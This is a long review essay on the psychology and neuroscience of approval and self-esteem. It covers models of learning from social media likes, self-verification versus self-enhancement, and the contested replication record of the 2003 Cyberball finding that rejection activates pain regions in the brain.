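Much of the public worry about likes concerns teenagers. In *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback*, da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024) fitted Lindström and colleagues' model to 7,718 adolescents and 8,895 adults on Instagram. The adolescents' average learning rate was 44% higher than the adults', but people within each group varied so much that the difference was only 0.08 standard deviations. If the rates follow bell curves, a randomly chosen adolescent would have a higher learning rate than a randomly chosen adult about 52% of the time.

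The method also measures individuals poorly. When the researchers simulated users with known learning rates and then estimated those rates from the simulated posts, the true and estimated values correlated at only 0.18. Averages over thousands of people can still reveal a group difference, but one teenager's estimate is very weak evidence of that teenager's true learning rate. This makes it hard to trust the researchers' attempt to relate such estimates to the size of brain regions in a much smaller sample.

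In one experiment, 92 adolescents and 102 adults posted memes and received many likes in the first half and few in the second. Adolescents' mood fell by about 6 points on a 100-point scale when likes became scarce, and adults' by about 3. Because the scarce half always came second, adolescents may just have got bored sooner. The researchers reported no difference in posting speed between the two halves, so they did not reproduce the main effect found by Lindström and colleagues. Likes seem to affect how people feel more reliably than how often they post.

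Posting speed is also a narrow measure of learning to earn approval. The models treat a joke, a political rant and a picture of a cat as the same action, so they can't show whether people learn which of these gets likes. Lindström and colleagues cite a study in which users whose posts were rated negatively went on to write worse ones, so if those users were trying to learn what others approve of, they were not succeeding.

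### Changing one's view of oneself

A momentary rise in self-esteem is also different from a lasting change in what someone believes about herself. Newer models of how these beliefs change include several ways people can discount feedback. In *Causal attributions shape the formation of novel ability self-beliefs* (2026), people adjust their view of their own ability after each result, with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. Another parameter, s, measures how much they discount results they attribute to outside causes, from 0 (they learn from them as usual) to 1 (they ignore them).

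A similar term could explain why random exclusion did not lower self-esteem in Leary's experiments. Will and colleagues' model has no such term, so a thumbs-down from a rater known to be drunk would count as much as any other.

People's existing beliefs also affect what they learn. *Initial Expectations and Confidence Affect the Formation of Novel Self-Beliefs* (2025) points to starting expectations and confidence as influences on new self-beliefs. In *Self-utility distance as a computational approach to understanding self-concept clarity* (2025), the best model pulled each update towards the person's existing self-concept. According to *Selective Integration of Social Feedback Promotes a Stable and Positively Biased Self‐Concept* (2025), people prefer to take in feedback that fits how they see themselves, particularly when it could also improve that view.

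Self-evaluation may not depend only on approval. *When Collaboration Falters, Insensitivity to How Our Actions Affect Others* (2025) suggests that people judge themselves mainly by how well they behaved given whom they were dealing with. Someone might approve of herself for investing little with an uncooperative partner, even though the partner is unlikely to approve.

In *Self-esteem instability in major depressive disorder*, Bilgin, Candemir and colleagues (2026) found that depressed patients changed their predictions of their own rank in a game more than healthy people did, after both good and bad news. The 60 patients and 30 healthy participants counted dice on a screen, supposedly in competition with 11 others. Before each round, they predicted their rank, and afterwards they received a fake one. The patients' large changes are nearly the opposite of the slow learning about oneself that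 accompanied low self-esteem in the 2020 study.

Bilgin and colleagues interpret this as unstable self-esteem, but they didn't measure self-esteem during the task. The way they generated the ranks suggests another explanation. Each new rank was the previous one plus or minus a random step of up to four places, so the best prediction was usually close to the last rank. People who changed their predictions a lot were therefore following the evidence well. The healthy participants, who on average began by expecting to come second out of 12, may have been holding on to a flattering belief. The results may not conflict with the 2020 study, because all the patients were taking antidepressants and rank in a counting contest is closer to status than to being liked.

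A complete model would also have to explain how self-esteem leads people to act. *A computational framework to study the etiology of grandiose narcissism* (2025) attempts this in a simulation. Self-esteem rises or falls with other people's responses but also decays constantly, and the gap between self-esteem and the need for admiration drives a person to seek more admiration. Because of the decay, no amount of admiration satisfies for long. Rising expectations have much the same effect in Will and colleagues' model, so under either model a person would have to keep seeking new approval. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by giving people a break from all feedback. Decay would continue to lower self-esteem during the break, whereas expectations would not change without new feedback.

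Evidence about the baseline is still the hardest to get, because it requires following people for years. The *Longitudinal THRIVE study protocol* (2026) describes a long-term study that will use a modified version of Will and colleagues' task with young people who experienced adversity in childhood. If early rejection has a lasting effect on the sociometer, these young people should have lower baselines than others even when they expect the same approval and react to surprises in the same way.

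## When people with low self-esteem choose unfavourable feedback

The psychologist William Swann and colleagues found that people with a low opinion of themselves often prefer the company of someone who shares that opinion. This is surprising if approval is simply a reward, because everyone should then seek it, and people who get little of it should want it most, as the children who had just been alone seemed to in Gewirtz and Baer's experiment.

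Swann explains this by self-verification, the wish for feedback that confirms one's view of oneself. People use their self-views to predict how others will treat them and to decide how to act, so evidence against a self-view unsettles them even when it is flattering. The rival motive is self-enhancement, the wish for favourable feedback whatever one thinks of oneself. Both motives lead people with positive self-views to seek praise, so researchers can tell the motives apart only in people with negative self-views.

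### Choosing between an admirer and a critic

In *Why People Self-Verify*, Swann, Stein-Seroussi and Giesler (1992) had people choose which of two evaluators to meet. One had supposedly formed a favourable impression of them and the other an unfavourable one. *The Trouble with Change* (Swann, 1997) reports that people with positive self-views preferred the favourable evaluator, while people with negative self-views preferred the unfavourable one.

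Participants thought aloud into a tape recorder as they chose. One person with low self-esteem liked the favourable evaluation but doubted that it was correct, and picked the critic, who "seems to know more about me". Raters then sorted the reasons people gave. Those with positive self-views chose the admirer both because praise was pleasant and because it matched what they believed about themselves. Among those with negative self-views, this match with their own beliefs best explained the choice.

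In *Is Identity Per Se Irrelevant?*, Gregg (2009) doubts that the recordings reveal a wish for confirmation. The raters' definition of self-verification required the evaluator to put the speaker at ease by confirming a self-view. All three published examples mention the critic's accuracy, but only one mentions feeling at ease. So the recordings are good evidence that people thought the critic was right, but much weaker evidence that they found this comforting.

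The finding that people with low self-esteem choose unfavourable feedback has held up fairly well. Swann counts more than a dozen replications in different laboratories. In one, people with negative self-views chose the critic even when they could take part in a different experiment instead, so they weren't just avoiding the admirer. Gregg describes another in which depressed people mostly chose to read an unfavourable assessment of their personality over a favourable one.

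*Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?* (Kwang and Swann, 2010) lists many of these studies with their sizes, and most were small. The study that offered a different experiment had 25 participants, and the study on depression had 73. For the first 1992 study, which had 81 participants, the paper gives a self-verification effect equivalent to a correlation of only 0.13. That could easily be due to chance, and it is hard to reconcile with Swann's account of a clear reversal. But most of the other effects on choice were between 0.2 and 0.5, so the finding doesn't depend on that study.

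### What people choose in a hurry

To tell whether feedback matches their self-view, people have to recall that self-view and compare the feedback with it. This takes some effort, whereas recognising praise takes almost none. Swann and colleagues reasoned in 1990 that people who couldn't make the comparison would choose the praise.

Researchers rushed some participants' choices and had others rehearse a phone number while choosing. Under either pressure, people with negative self-views tended to choose the admiring evaluator, like everyone else. Once the pressure was off, they switched to the critical one. One of these experiments had 51 participants, according to Kwang and Swann, so the evidence again comes from small samples. But distraction alone probably doesn't explain the result, because careless choices should split about evenly between the two evaluators.

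The experiments also make it less likely that some other trait that goes with low self-esteem, such as gloominess, explains the preference for critics, because rehearsing a phone number changed that preference and doesn't make people less gloomy.

*The Saboteur Within* (Ashokkumar and Swann, 2020) describes research in which people with low self-esteem similarly discounted compliments from romantic partners because the compliments clashed with their self-views. When they thought about a compliment concretely, as a remark about a particular thing they had done, they enjoyed it as much as people with high self-esteem did. Concrete thinking may have kept them from comparing the compliment with their general view of themselves. In other studies, however, people with low self-esteem benefited from the more abstract exercise of writing about why their partner admired them. Ashokkumar and Swann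 reconcile these results by distinguishing kinds of abstract thinking, but because their account can explain both results, it is hard to test with either.

Ashokkumar and Swann regard the immediate liking for approval as instinctive. They cite research showing that infants of four and a half months preferred the melody of approving voices, and that five-month-olds preferred to look at smiling faces. The preference for confirming feedback appears only by mid-childhood, presumably because children must first have a self-view to confirm. The infant findings give some support to the idea that approval is a primary reward, but babies of that age have already heard approving voices during hundreds of feeds, so they may have learned the preference. The speed of the response doesn't show that it is unlearned either, since adults also respond quickly to learned rewards, such as the sight of a banknote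 on the pavement.

### Husbands, wives and dates

In *Embracing the Bitter “Truth”* (1992), Swann and colleagues found the same pattern in marriages, where the other person's opinion matters more than a stranger's does in a laboratory. People with positive self-views were more committed to spouses who thought well of them, and people with negative self-views were more committed to spouses who thought poorly of them.

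A second study, published in 1994, compared 165 married people with 179 who were dating, according to Kwang and Swann. Married people's intimacy depended on whether their partner's view of them matched their own (a self-verification effect of 0.30), not on how favourable it was (0.00). For dating people, intimacy depended on favourability (0.19) and not on the match (0.00). Even married people with positive self-views felt less intimate with spouses whose opinion of them was extremely high.

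Swann and colleagues think people who are dating want above all to keep the relationship going, so criticism alarms them. Once they feel secure, they are free to want understanding. But the studies could not assign people to partners. A couple who have lived together for years know each other's faults, and Gregg points out that people will almost by definition feel closer to someone who sees them as they see themselves. He also suggests that people whose spouses treat them badly may persuade themselves that they are committed, to justify having stayed. The marriage studies are useful because real relationships are at stake, but they can't show that people want their spouses to have a low opinion of them.

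Other research on couples supports self-enhancement. Murray, Holmes and Griffin studied how partners see each other's interpersonal qualities, such as warmth. In one sample of 178 married people, satisfaction rose with how favourably the partner saw them (0.34), but hardly at all with how closely that view matched their own (0.02). The qualities involved may explain the difference, because a partner who tells someone they are bad at sport can still love them, while one who tells them they are cold and thoughtless may not.

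### Feelings, judgements and choices

The general case for self-enhancement is strong. People claim credit for their successes and blame circumstances for their failures, and most feel better after praise than after criticism. In *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment*, Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues pooled studies of unrealistically positive self-views and concluded that such views are good for personal adjustment but have mixed effects on relationships.

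Much of the evidence is ambiguous, though. Kwang and Swann estimate that about 70% of people in an unselected sample have positive self-views, so if researchers don't measure self-views, a preference for praise could come from either self-enhancement or self-verification. Reviewers had often cited a 1993 article by Constantine Sedikides as proof that self-enhancement is stronger, but only one of its six studies measured self-views, and in that study the effects were nearly equal (0.50 for self-enhancement and 0.46 for self-verification).

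Kwang and Swann therefore pooled only studies that measured self-views. They counted an overall preference for favourable feedback as self-enhancement. For self-verification, they measured how much stronger this preference was in people with positive self-views than in people with negative ones. The two effects can coexist. If E and V are their sizes, people with negative self-views should prefer praise by roughly E − V, where a negative number means that they prefer criticism. The last column of the table gives this estimate, which assumes that the two groups are equally large.

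| Response | Studies | Enhancement (E) | Verification (V) | E − V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings about feedback | 25 | 0.29 | 0.13 | +0.16 |
| Judgements, such as accuracy and causes | 38 | 0.18 | 0.30 | −0.12 |
| Choice of feedback or evaluator | 19 | 0.22 | 0.25 | −0.03 |
| Relationship quality, high risk of rejection | 10 | 0.31 | 0.08 | +0.23 |
| Relationship quality, low risk of rejection | 5 | 0.05 | 0.19 | −0.14 |

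People with negative self-views apparently enjoy praise more than criticism, though the difference is smaller than it is for other people. When they choose between favourable and unfavourable feedback, they split about evenly, which is still surprising if approval is a reward.

Kwang and Swann report that verification was significantly stronger than enhancement for both judgements and choices, but their published figures imply that they made an error in testing this. The gap between the two effects on choice averaged 0.028, with a standard deviation of 0.25 across studies. Their test statistic matches a standard error of about 0.006, which comes from dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of participants (1,624). Because the standard deviation is between studies, they should have divided by the square root of the number of studies (19), which gives a standard error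 of about 0.057, twice the size of the gap. With the same correction, the gap for judgements isn't clearly different from zero either. The result for feelings still holds, as do both results for relationships, though one of those comes from only five studies.

The two effects were also close for judgements of accuracy alone, at 0.31 for enhancement and 0.33 for verification. So the evidence supports the idea that feelings follow praise, but doesn't clearly support the idea that thoughts follow the self-view.

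While reviewing the evidence, Kwang and Swann also decided which relationship studies carried a high risk of rejection, partly in light of an experiment by Rudich and Vallacher. When the critic in that experiment seemed likely to reject participants altogether, self-verification reversed, and people with negative self-views were keenest on the favourable evaluator. The experiment needs repeating because it had only 50 participants, but its result fits Leary and Gabriel's distinction between approval and acceptance. People may put up with someone's low opinion of them unless they expect that person to leave.

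### Why would anyone choose criticism?

Few people have negative views of themselves, which limits how far these findings apply to people in general. In one of Gregg's samples, only a quarter of participants thought themselves unattractive, and fewer thought themselves unintelligent. In the 2020 brain study, even people from the bottom tenth for self-esteem rated themselves above the midpoint of the scale on average. Gregg also notes that depressed people wanted friends and dating partners to see them less positively than cheerful people wanted to be seen, but never negatively. Most people with low self-esteem are therefore better described as wanting less praise than as wanting criticism.

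Swann and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that people with low self-esteem choose unfavourable feedback in order to improve. Even Gregg, their critic, thinks this explanation is unlikely to account for the findings.

Avoiding later disappointment is a more plausible explanation, and it requires no motive beyond the desire for approval. Suppose that meeting an admirer brings 1 unit of pleasure now, but a woman with low self-esteem thinks there is a 60% chance that the admirer will come to think less of her, which would take away 3 units. The meeting is worth 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.8 to her. If meeting a critic takes away 0.5 units and carries no later risk, she should choose the critic. A woman who thinks the chance of losing the admirer's approval is 10% would value meeting the admirer at +0.7.

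If neither evaluator appeals to a person with low self-esteem, she should take any neutral way out. Most people who could have joined a different experiment didn't, so the critic must have had some appeal. The dating studies also fit poorly with the idea that people choose critics to avoid disappointing an admirer. A new partner has plenty of time to become disappointed, yet people with low self-esteem who were dating still preferred to be admired.

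Gregg thinks people with low self-esteem choose the critic because the critic's feedback seems credible to them. People who believe they are dull can't take seriously an evaluator who calls them fascinating, however much they would like it to be true. Similarly, a patient might prefer a gloomy doctor to a cheerful one who has misread the scan. Gregg's theory also explains the effect of haste, since working out whether praise is true takes more effort than noticing that it is pleasant.

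Gregg asked people how they would react to hypothetical feedback. Among 179 participants, those with lower self-esteem found criticism more plausible (a correlation of about 0.4 in size). But they wanted it to be true slightly less than other people did, whereas self-verification theory predicts they would want it more. In a second study of 141 people, almost everyone wanted flattering remarks to be true and critical ones to be false. These studies separate wanting from believing better than Swann's do, but imagining criticism is different from receiving it, and few participants had very negative self-views.

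Later physiological evidence is more favourable to Swann. Ashokkumar and Swann describe an experiment in which Ayduk and colleagues measured blood pressure, facial expression and posture. People with negative self-views reacted to praise as if threatened, and to criticism as if roused to meet a challenge. People with positive self-views showed the opposite pattern. If people with low self-esteem merely found praise unconvincing, it should have bored them rather than threatened them. But praise also raises others' expectations for next time, which could be threatening for reasons that have little to do with identity.

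Swann also reports that people who suspect that others like them too much try to lower those opinions. Gregg replies that people often feel obliged to correct a mistake, especially one made by a husband or wife. A flattering evaluator with excellent evidence would provide a clearer test of the two theories. Gregg's account predicts that people with low self-esteem would welcome proof that they are better than they thought, while Swann's predicts that they would resist it, at least when they are certain of their self-view. Gregg mentions an unpublished study in which credible praise made such people anxious, but he says they may have been upset to realise that they still couldn't believe it.

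### Learning from praise while protecting a self-view

People can protect a self-view by choosing who evaluates them, but also by learning selectively from the feedback they get. In *Learning About the Self*, Elder, Davis and Hughes (2022) built a learning model in which people want a self-view that is both positive and coherent, and tested it on 46 students. In *A Fluid Self-Concept* (2023), they repeated the task with 46 students in a brain scanner.

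The students in the scanner study gave a recorded interview. They later rated themselves from 1 to 7 on 148 positive traits, such as "witty" and "honest". After each rating, they saw how members of the university's admissions committee had supposedly rated them. Finally, they rated themselves on every trait again.

The model treats the traits as a network. The researchers had asked 178 other people which traits depend on which, and linked two traits if more than a quarter agreed. If being witty depends on being outgoing, for example, someone who stops thinking of herself as outgoing may also have to stop thinking of herself as witty. Changing a trait that many others depend on would therefore disturb more of the self-concept.

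Each trait has an expected rating E, which starts at the midpoint of 4. When feedback F arrives for one trait, the model updates that trait and the traits connected to it:

E(new) = E + α × (F − E*) / (1 + d)

Here E* is the expected rating of the trait that received the feedback, and d is the number of links between that trait and the one being updated. The learning rate α can differ between feedback that is better than expected and feedback that is worse. Suppose α is 0.2 and the committee rates a student two points above the expected rating for "outgoing". The expected rating for "outgoing" then rises by 0.4, the ratings expected for directly linked traits rise by 0.2, and those for traits two links away rise by about 0.13.

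Using separate learning rates for positive and negative feedback made the model fit much better, and so did letting changes spread through the network. In both studies, Elder and colleagues found that students learned more from positive than from negative feedback, and changed their self-views less for traits that many other traits depend on. The first pattern looks like self-enhancement and the second like a mild form of self-verification. In the scanner, vmPFC activity rose more after positive feedback and fell more after negative feedback when a trait had more traits depending on it.

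But the better fit of separate learning rates is weak evidence for self-enhancement. A student might give herself 6 on everything and ignore the committee's ratings. For her, good news is a rating of 6 or 7 and bad news is a rating of 4 or less. If these average 6.5 and 2.5 and are equally common, the model can keep its expectation at 6 only if its learning rate is seven times as high for good news, because good ratings are on average 0.5 above the expectation and bad ratings are 3.5 below it. She would appear to have a strong positive learning bias even though she had learned nothing from the ratings.

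Comparing self-ratings before and after feedback is a better test, and several such experiments have also found larger changes after praise. However, most students think well of themselves, so praise usually fits their self-views and criticism usually doesn't. *Selective Integration of Social Feedback Promotes a Stable and Positively Biased Self‐Concept* separates the effect of positivity from the effect of congruence with self-views by first asking people whether each trait describes them. For someone who says she isn't sociable, a lower rating than she gave herself counts as negative but congruent. Across the paper's experiments, congruence had a strong effect on how much people changed their self-ratings, and positivity had a moderate one.

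That is the clearest evidence so far that both motives shape learning, but negative self-views were probably rare among the participants. At least one of the experiments excluded anyone who scored above 19 on a depression questionnaire, and the motives conflict most in those people.

Brotzeller and Gollwitzer (2024), in *Exploring Asymmetries in Self-Concept Change After Discrepant Feedback*, found a different pattern in a much larger sample. In four studies with 1,438 people in total, people changed their self-views more when feedback was worse than those views than when it was better. Neither motive predicts this for people who mostly think well of themselves. The positive bias in learning may therefore depend on the task, so it would be premature to include it in a general model of how people respond to approval.

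### A fast liking and a slower check

The simplest model that fits people's choices adds a second term to the value of praise:

attraction = w × F − k × |F − S|

F is how favourable the evaluation is, S is how favourably the person sees herself, w is how much she likes praise, and k is how much a mismatch puts her off. Nobody has fitted this formula to Swann's data, but it shows how the two responses could work together.

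Suppose a woman rates herself at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, an admirer rates her at 0.8 and a critic at 0.2. If w is 1 and k is 2, the admirer scores 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.2 and the critic scores 0.2 − 2 × 0.1 = 0, so she picks the critic. If she has to choose too quickly to compare the evaluations with her self-view, the mismatch term drops out and she picks the admirer, who now scores 0.8 to the critic's 0.2. If she rated herself at 0.5, both evaluations would be equally far from her self-view, and she would choose the admirer however much she disliked a mismatch. Only people with quite negative self-views should prefer the critic.

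The prediction-error models of self-esteem lack this second term, so they may describe only the initial pleasure of being praised. If people with low self-esteem then dismiss the praise as untrue, the pleasure won't last and they will keep expecting little, as the slow learners in the 2020 study did.

Someone building a desire for approval into a machine would have to decide why it should check praise against its self-view. If Swann is right, people have a separate drive to keep their self-views stable, and a faithful copy would need one too. If Gregg is right, the machine would only need to estimate whether praise is true before counting it, which is simpler and would give it some protection against flattery. Either way, the check is only as reliable as the self-view, so a machine whose self-view was too low would dismiss accurate praise as flattery.

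## The 2003 brain scan behind the idea of social pain

Leary and Gabriel left open whether people mostly pursue acceptance or avoid rejection. If they mostly avoid rejection, the most important brain circuits may be those that make rejection unpleasant. According to one influential theory, these circuits overlap with those for physical pain.

The theory became famous largely because of one small experiment. In *Does Rejection Hurt?*, Eisenberger, Lieberman and Williams (2003) scanned people playing Cyberball, a virtual ball-tossing game, and found that exclusion activated the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC), a region that also responds to physical pain. Researchers have since scanned more than 1,800 people during the game, and most have not found activity there.

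### Thirteen students

The participants were 13 college students, according to Scientific American. Each went through three scans, always in the same order:

1. **Watching.** The researchers said that a technical problem prevented the participant from joining the game, so she could only watch the other two players.
2. **Inclusion.** She played with them.
3. **Exclusion.** She received seven throws, and then none for the remaining 45 or so.

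Participants then rated how excluded and distressed they had felt during the last scan. The dACC was more active during exclusion than during inclusion, and the increase in one part of it correlated with distress (r = 0.88). Critics later argued that the usual way of selecting voxels inflates such correlations. The anterior insula, which also responds to pain, was more active during exclusion too, but its activity did not correlate with distress.

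Among the 13 participants, those with more activity in the right ventral prefrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobe, reported less distress (r = −0.68) and had less dACC activity (r = −0.81). Eisenberger and colleagues suggested that this region reduces distress by reducing dACC activity, but correlations in such a small sample are weak evidence for that.

The watching scan has received less attention, but it is harder for the theory to explain. The dACC was also more active during watching than during inclusion. The peak was only about 2 millimetres from the peak for exclusion, and the statistical evidence for the difference was slightly stronger (t = 4.34, compared with 3.36). Eisenberger and colleagues describe watching as "implicit" exclusion, which the brain may register even when nobody is to blame. But they didn't ask how distressed people felt while watching, because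 the question would have spoiled the cover story.

A simpler explanation is that the dACC was less active when people were playing than when they weren't. A direct comparison of exclusion with watching would have tested this, but the article doesn't report one. Eisenberger and colleagues reasonably argue that attention can't explain the result, since playing should demand more attention than watching, but this doesn't show that watching was painful.

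### Why rejection might use the pain system

Young mammals die without their carers, so they need something to keep them close. Eisenberger and colleagues proposed that the social attachment system "piggybacked" on the older system for physical pain, which was already good at getting an animal's attention and making it act.

In *Social Pain and the Brain*, Eisenberger (2015) explains that pain has a sensory component (where it is and how strong) and an affective component (how much it bothers someone). The proposal is that social pain shares only the affective component. Patients with damage to the dACC or insula can sometimes say where a pain is but no longer mind it. Hypnotic suggestions that a pain is more unpleasant raise activity in the dACC, while suggestions that it is more intense raise activity in the primary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. Eisenberger also mentions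 a patient born with a disorder of the sensory component who reported feeling pain for the first time after a younger sibling died.

Animal studies provide some support for a link with attachment. Hamster mothers with damage to the cingulate cortex stopped keeping their pups near, and squirrel monkeys with similar damage stopped making the calls that reunite them with their group. Some patients became less shy and less concerned about other people's opinions after surgeons cut part of their dACC.

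This evidence is better than a brain scan in one respect, because it shows that damaging the region changes social behaviour. But some of the animal lesions included ventral parts of the cingulate, and surgery on the dACC also reduced other negative emotions, so the patients may just have worried less in general.

### The replication record

Meta-analyses of brain scans usually use the peak coordinates that each study reports. A common method turns each peak into a small three-dimensional bell curve, narrower for larger studies, and finds places where the curves from different studies overlap more than they would by chance.

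The first such analysis of Cyberball, by Cacioppo and colleagues in 2013, covered more than 240 players. According to Neuroscience News, exclusion reliably engaged the anterior insula, part of the left anterior cingulate and part of the orbitofrontal cortex, but the researchers were surprised to find no reliable activity in the dACC. Vijayakumar, Cheng and Pfeifer (2017), in *Neural correlates of social exclusion across ages*, also found none, whether they pooled different kinds of exclusion or looked only at the 29 studies that used Cyberball.

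Rotge, Lemogne and colleagues (2015) pooled 46 articles with 940 participants in *A meta-analysis of the anterior cingulate contribution to social pain*. They found that both the dorsal and ventral parts of the anterior cingulate responded to social pain and followed reported distress. However, they looked only within the anterior cingulate, so their analysis can't show how its activity compares with the rest of the brain. Distress was linked more specifically to the lower and front parts of the cingulate, and Cyberball engaged the dorsal part less than other tasks did.

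In the largest analysis, *Social exclusion reliably engages the default network*, Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Spreng (2021) pooled 53 Cyberball studies with 1,817 participants. Exclusion reliably engaged the vACC, the posterior cingulate, the posterior insula and parts of the frontal and occipital lobes. It did not reliably engage the dACC, even at a looser statistical threshold.

They also checked where individual studies had found activity. Fourteen reported a peak in the dACC, but six of these peaks were outside it, even with the researchers' generous boundary. Four other studies had peaks inside the boundary but called the area something else. According to the abstract, fewer than 15% of studies had peaks in the dACC, but the counts in the article imply 15% (8 of 53), or 23% if the four mislabelled studies are included.

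The meta-analysis is strong evidence against an effect of exclusion on the dACC as large as the original one, but weak evidence against a small effect, because small studies often miss small effects. The 2003 result implies a difference between exclusion and inclusion of about 0.93 standard deviations. The studies in the meta-analysis had 34 participants on average. With that many people and a common threshold (p < 0.001), a study would detect a true difference of 0.93 at a given spot about 97% of the time, but a difference of 0.3 only about 7% of the time.

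In *Meta-analytic evidence for the role of the anterior cingulate cortex in social pain* (2015), an editorial on the meta-analysis by Rotge and colleagues, Eisenberger suggests why Cyberball might not engage the dACC much. The players who reject participants are strangers, some participants doubt the game is real, and others may calm themselves down. She argues that researchers shouldn't expect the region to respond in people who don't feel hurt.

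Eisenberger's defence is reasonable, and the usual questionnaires can't rule it out, because some of their items mainly measure who got the ball. But Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Spreng separately analysed 20 studies in which participants reported more distress after exclusion, and still found no reliable dACC activity. Also, if Cyberball is too mild to activate the dACC reliably, it is hard to see why 13 students playing it showed such a large effect.

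### Being excluded or having nothing to do

Several of the regions that do respond reliably belong to the default network, a set of connected regions active when people think about themselves and others. Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Spreng suggest that excluded players may be wondering why the others are leaving them out. But the default network also tends to be less active when people are busy with a task, and excluded players have less to do than included ones.

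Labek and Viviani (2024), in *Reassessing the Neural Correlates of Social Exclusion*, therefore made the comparison missing in 2003. They scanned 26 people while they watched the game, played it and were left out. The scans measured blood flow, a technique that suits states lasting minutes. Exclusion raised activity in the vACC and the inferior frontal gyrus, on the side of the frontal lobe, compared with playing. Watching raised activity in much the same areas.

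Activity in these two regions was somewhat higher during exclusion than during watching, but the difference was significant only when the researchers tested the regions separately instead of searching the whole brain. Much of the activity that earlier studies attributed to exclusion may therefore come from not playing. Labek and Viviani think these areas may help people interpret a situation and evaluate the goals of others' actions, which people would do whether they were excluded or watching.

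They found no effect of exclusion in the dACC, even without correcting for the number of tests. This null result deserves less weight than the overlap between watching and exclusion, because the sample was small and their method is less sensitive higher in the brain, where the dACC lies.

The vACC responds more to exclusion than to inclusion in Cyberball, but Kim and Sul's review found that it also responds to acceptance. It therefore isn't a straightforward replacement for the dACC as the site of social pain.

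### Is the dACC responding to surprise?

The dACC also responds when something conflicts with what people expect or intend. Players in Cyberball don't expect to be excluded, so the activity found in 2003 could reflect surprise rather than hurt.

In 2006, Somerville and colleagues tried to separate the effect of rejection from the effect of violated expectations. Participants saw photographs of strangers, said whether they would like each one, and then learned whether that person liked them. The dACC responded more when the stranger's answer differed from the participant's, while the lowest part of the vACC responded more to acceptance than to rejection.

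Eisenberger objects that these categories mix different experiences. When neither person likes the other, the participant has been turned down but probably doesn't care. When the participant likes someone who doesn't like her back, the trial counts as a mismatch, but it is also the most hurtful outcome. Somerville and colleagues did not ask how people felt after each kind of trial. They also may not have measured expectations, since someone can like a stranger without expecting to be liked back.

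Cooper and colleagues (2014) used real speed dates and analysed all four outcomes separately:

| Participant's answer | Partner's answer | Do the answers match? | Name of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Match |
| Yes | No | No | Rejection |
| No | Yes | No | Unrequited interest |
| No | No | Yes | Disinterest |

People were least happy after rejection, and the dACC was more active after rejection than after disinterest. Eisenberger takes this as evidence that the dACC responds to hurt rather than surprise. But the answers differ in rejection and match in disinterest, so a region that responded only to mismatches would produce the same result. Comparing rejection with unrequited interest would be a better test, because the answers differ in both but only rejection should hurt. Eisenberger doesn't report that comparison.

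An experiment by Kawamoto and colleagues (2012) is more convincing. They added a round of Cyberball in which participants got the ball more often than they expected. Exclusion activated the dACC but extra throws didn't, and a direct comparison of the two confirmed the difference. Surprise alone should have raised activity in both. However, people are also busier when they get extra throws, so this comparison makes the difference between playing and not playing even larger.

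Eisenberger also cites a 2011 experiment by Bolling and colleagues, in which the dACC responded more to exclusion than to an unexpected event in a non-social task. Yet in her editorial she cites what appears to be the same experiment as one in which the vACC, rather than the dACC, responded to exclusion. Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Spreng list a 2011 study by Bolling's group among those that lowered their statistical threshold to look for dACC activity. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for either side.

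In two studies, people showed dACC activity when they thought about a painful break-up, even though they knew in advance that they would be doing so. This suggests that surprise isn't necessary for dACC activity, though thinking about a break-up differs from being left out of a game in many other ways.

Eisenberger's own solution is that the dACC works like a smoke alarm, which needs both a detector for unusual conditions and a bell. Detecting a discrepancy and feeling distress would then be two parts of one process. This idea fits a 2011 meta-analysis of 192 studies, which found that negative emotion, physical pain and mental conflict all engaged the dACC. But it makes the theory harder to test, because dACC activity would support the theory whether people were hurt or only surprised.

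### Break-ups and burning heat

Cyberball may be too mild a rejection, so Kross, Berman and colleagues (2011) studied a more painful one in *Social rejection shares somatosensory representations with physical pain*. They recruited 40 people who had recently gone through an unwanted break-up. According to NEJM Clinician, participants looked at a photograph of their former partner while thinking about the rejection, or at a photograph of a friend while thinking about a good experience together. In other trials, they felt painful heat or mild warmth on the forearm. They rated the heat and the rejection as about equally distressing.

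The overlap was larger than the 2003 theory predicted. Looking at the former partner activated both affective pain regions and two regions that process the sensory side of pain, the secondary somatosensory cortex and dorsal posterior insula. Kross and colleagues compared the locations of this activity with those in more than 500 published studies and reported that activity there indicated physical pain with up to 88% accuracy. They concluded that rejection and physical pain share a sensory representation as well as distress.

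Three years later, some of the same researchers reached a different conclusion in *Separate neural representations for physical pain and social rejection* (Woo, Koban and colleagues, 2014). They analysed scans of 60 people, including the original 40, and compared patterns of activity within each region, as Wake and Izuma later did for praise and money.

Suppose heat raises activity in four voxels by 3, 1, 3 and 1 units, and rejection raises it by 3, 3, 1 and 1. The average increase is 2 units both times, so an ordinary analysis would show that the region responds to both, even though the two patterns are uncorrelated.

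Woo and colleagues trained one classifier to detect heat pain and another to detect rejection. Each classifier multiplies every voxel's activity by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The researchers then tested the classifiers on people whose scans were not used in training. Given two images from the same person, a classifier selected the one with the higher score, so chance accuracy was 50%.

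| Comparison | Pain classifier correct | Rejection classifier correct |
|---|---|---|
| Painful heat or warmth | 92% | 59% |
| Former partner or friend | 59% | 80% |
| Painful heat or former partner | 100% | 88% |

The 59% results were not significantly different from chance. But these classifiers were also trained to distinguish heat from rejection, which would make them less likely to use anything the two have in common. The classifiers show that distinct patterns exist but don't rule out shared ones.

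In a second analysis that deals with this problem, Woo and colleagues trained new classifiers on small areas of the brain to distinguish either heat from warmth or a former partner from a friend, then tested each on the other kind of pain. In the dACC, insula and secondary somatosensory cortex, classifiers worked for the kind of pain they were trained on but not for the other. Within the dACC, the patterns for heat and rejection correlated at only −0.04. Classifiers transferred between heat and rejection in several other areas, including the striatum and posterior cingulate, but none of these is a core pain region.

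The dACC patterns also seem to belong to different networks. In resting scans of 91 other people, activity in the pain pattern rose and fell with activity in the thalamus and posterior insula, which receive signals from the body. Activity in the rejection pattern correlated more strongly with activity in regions people use to think about others' minds.

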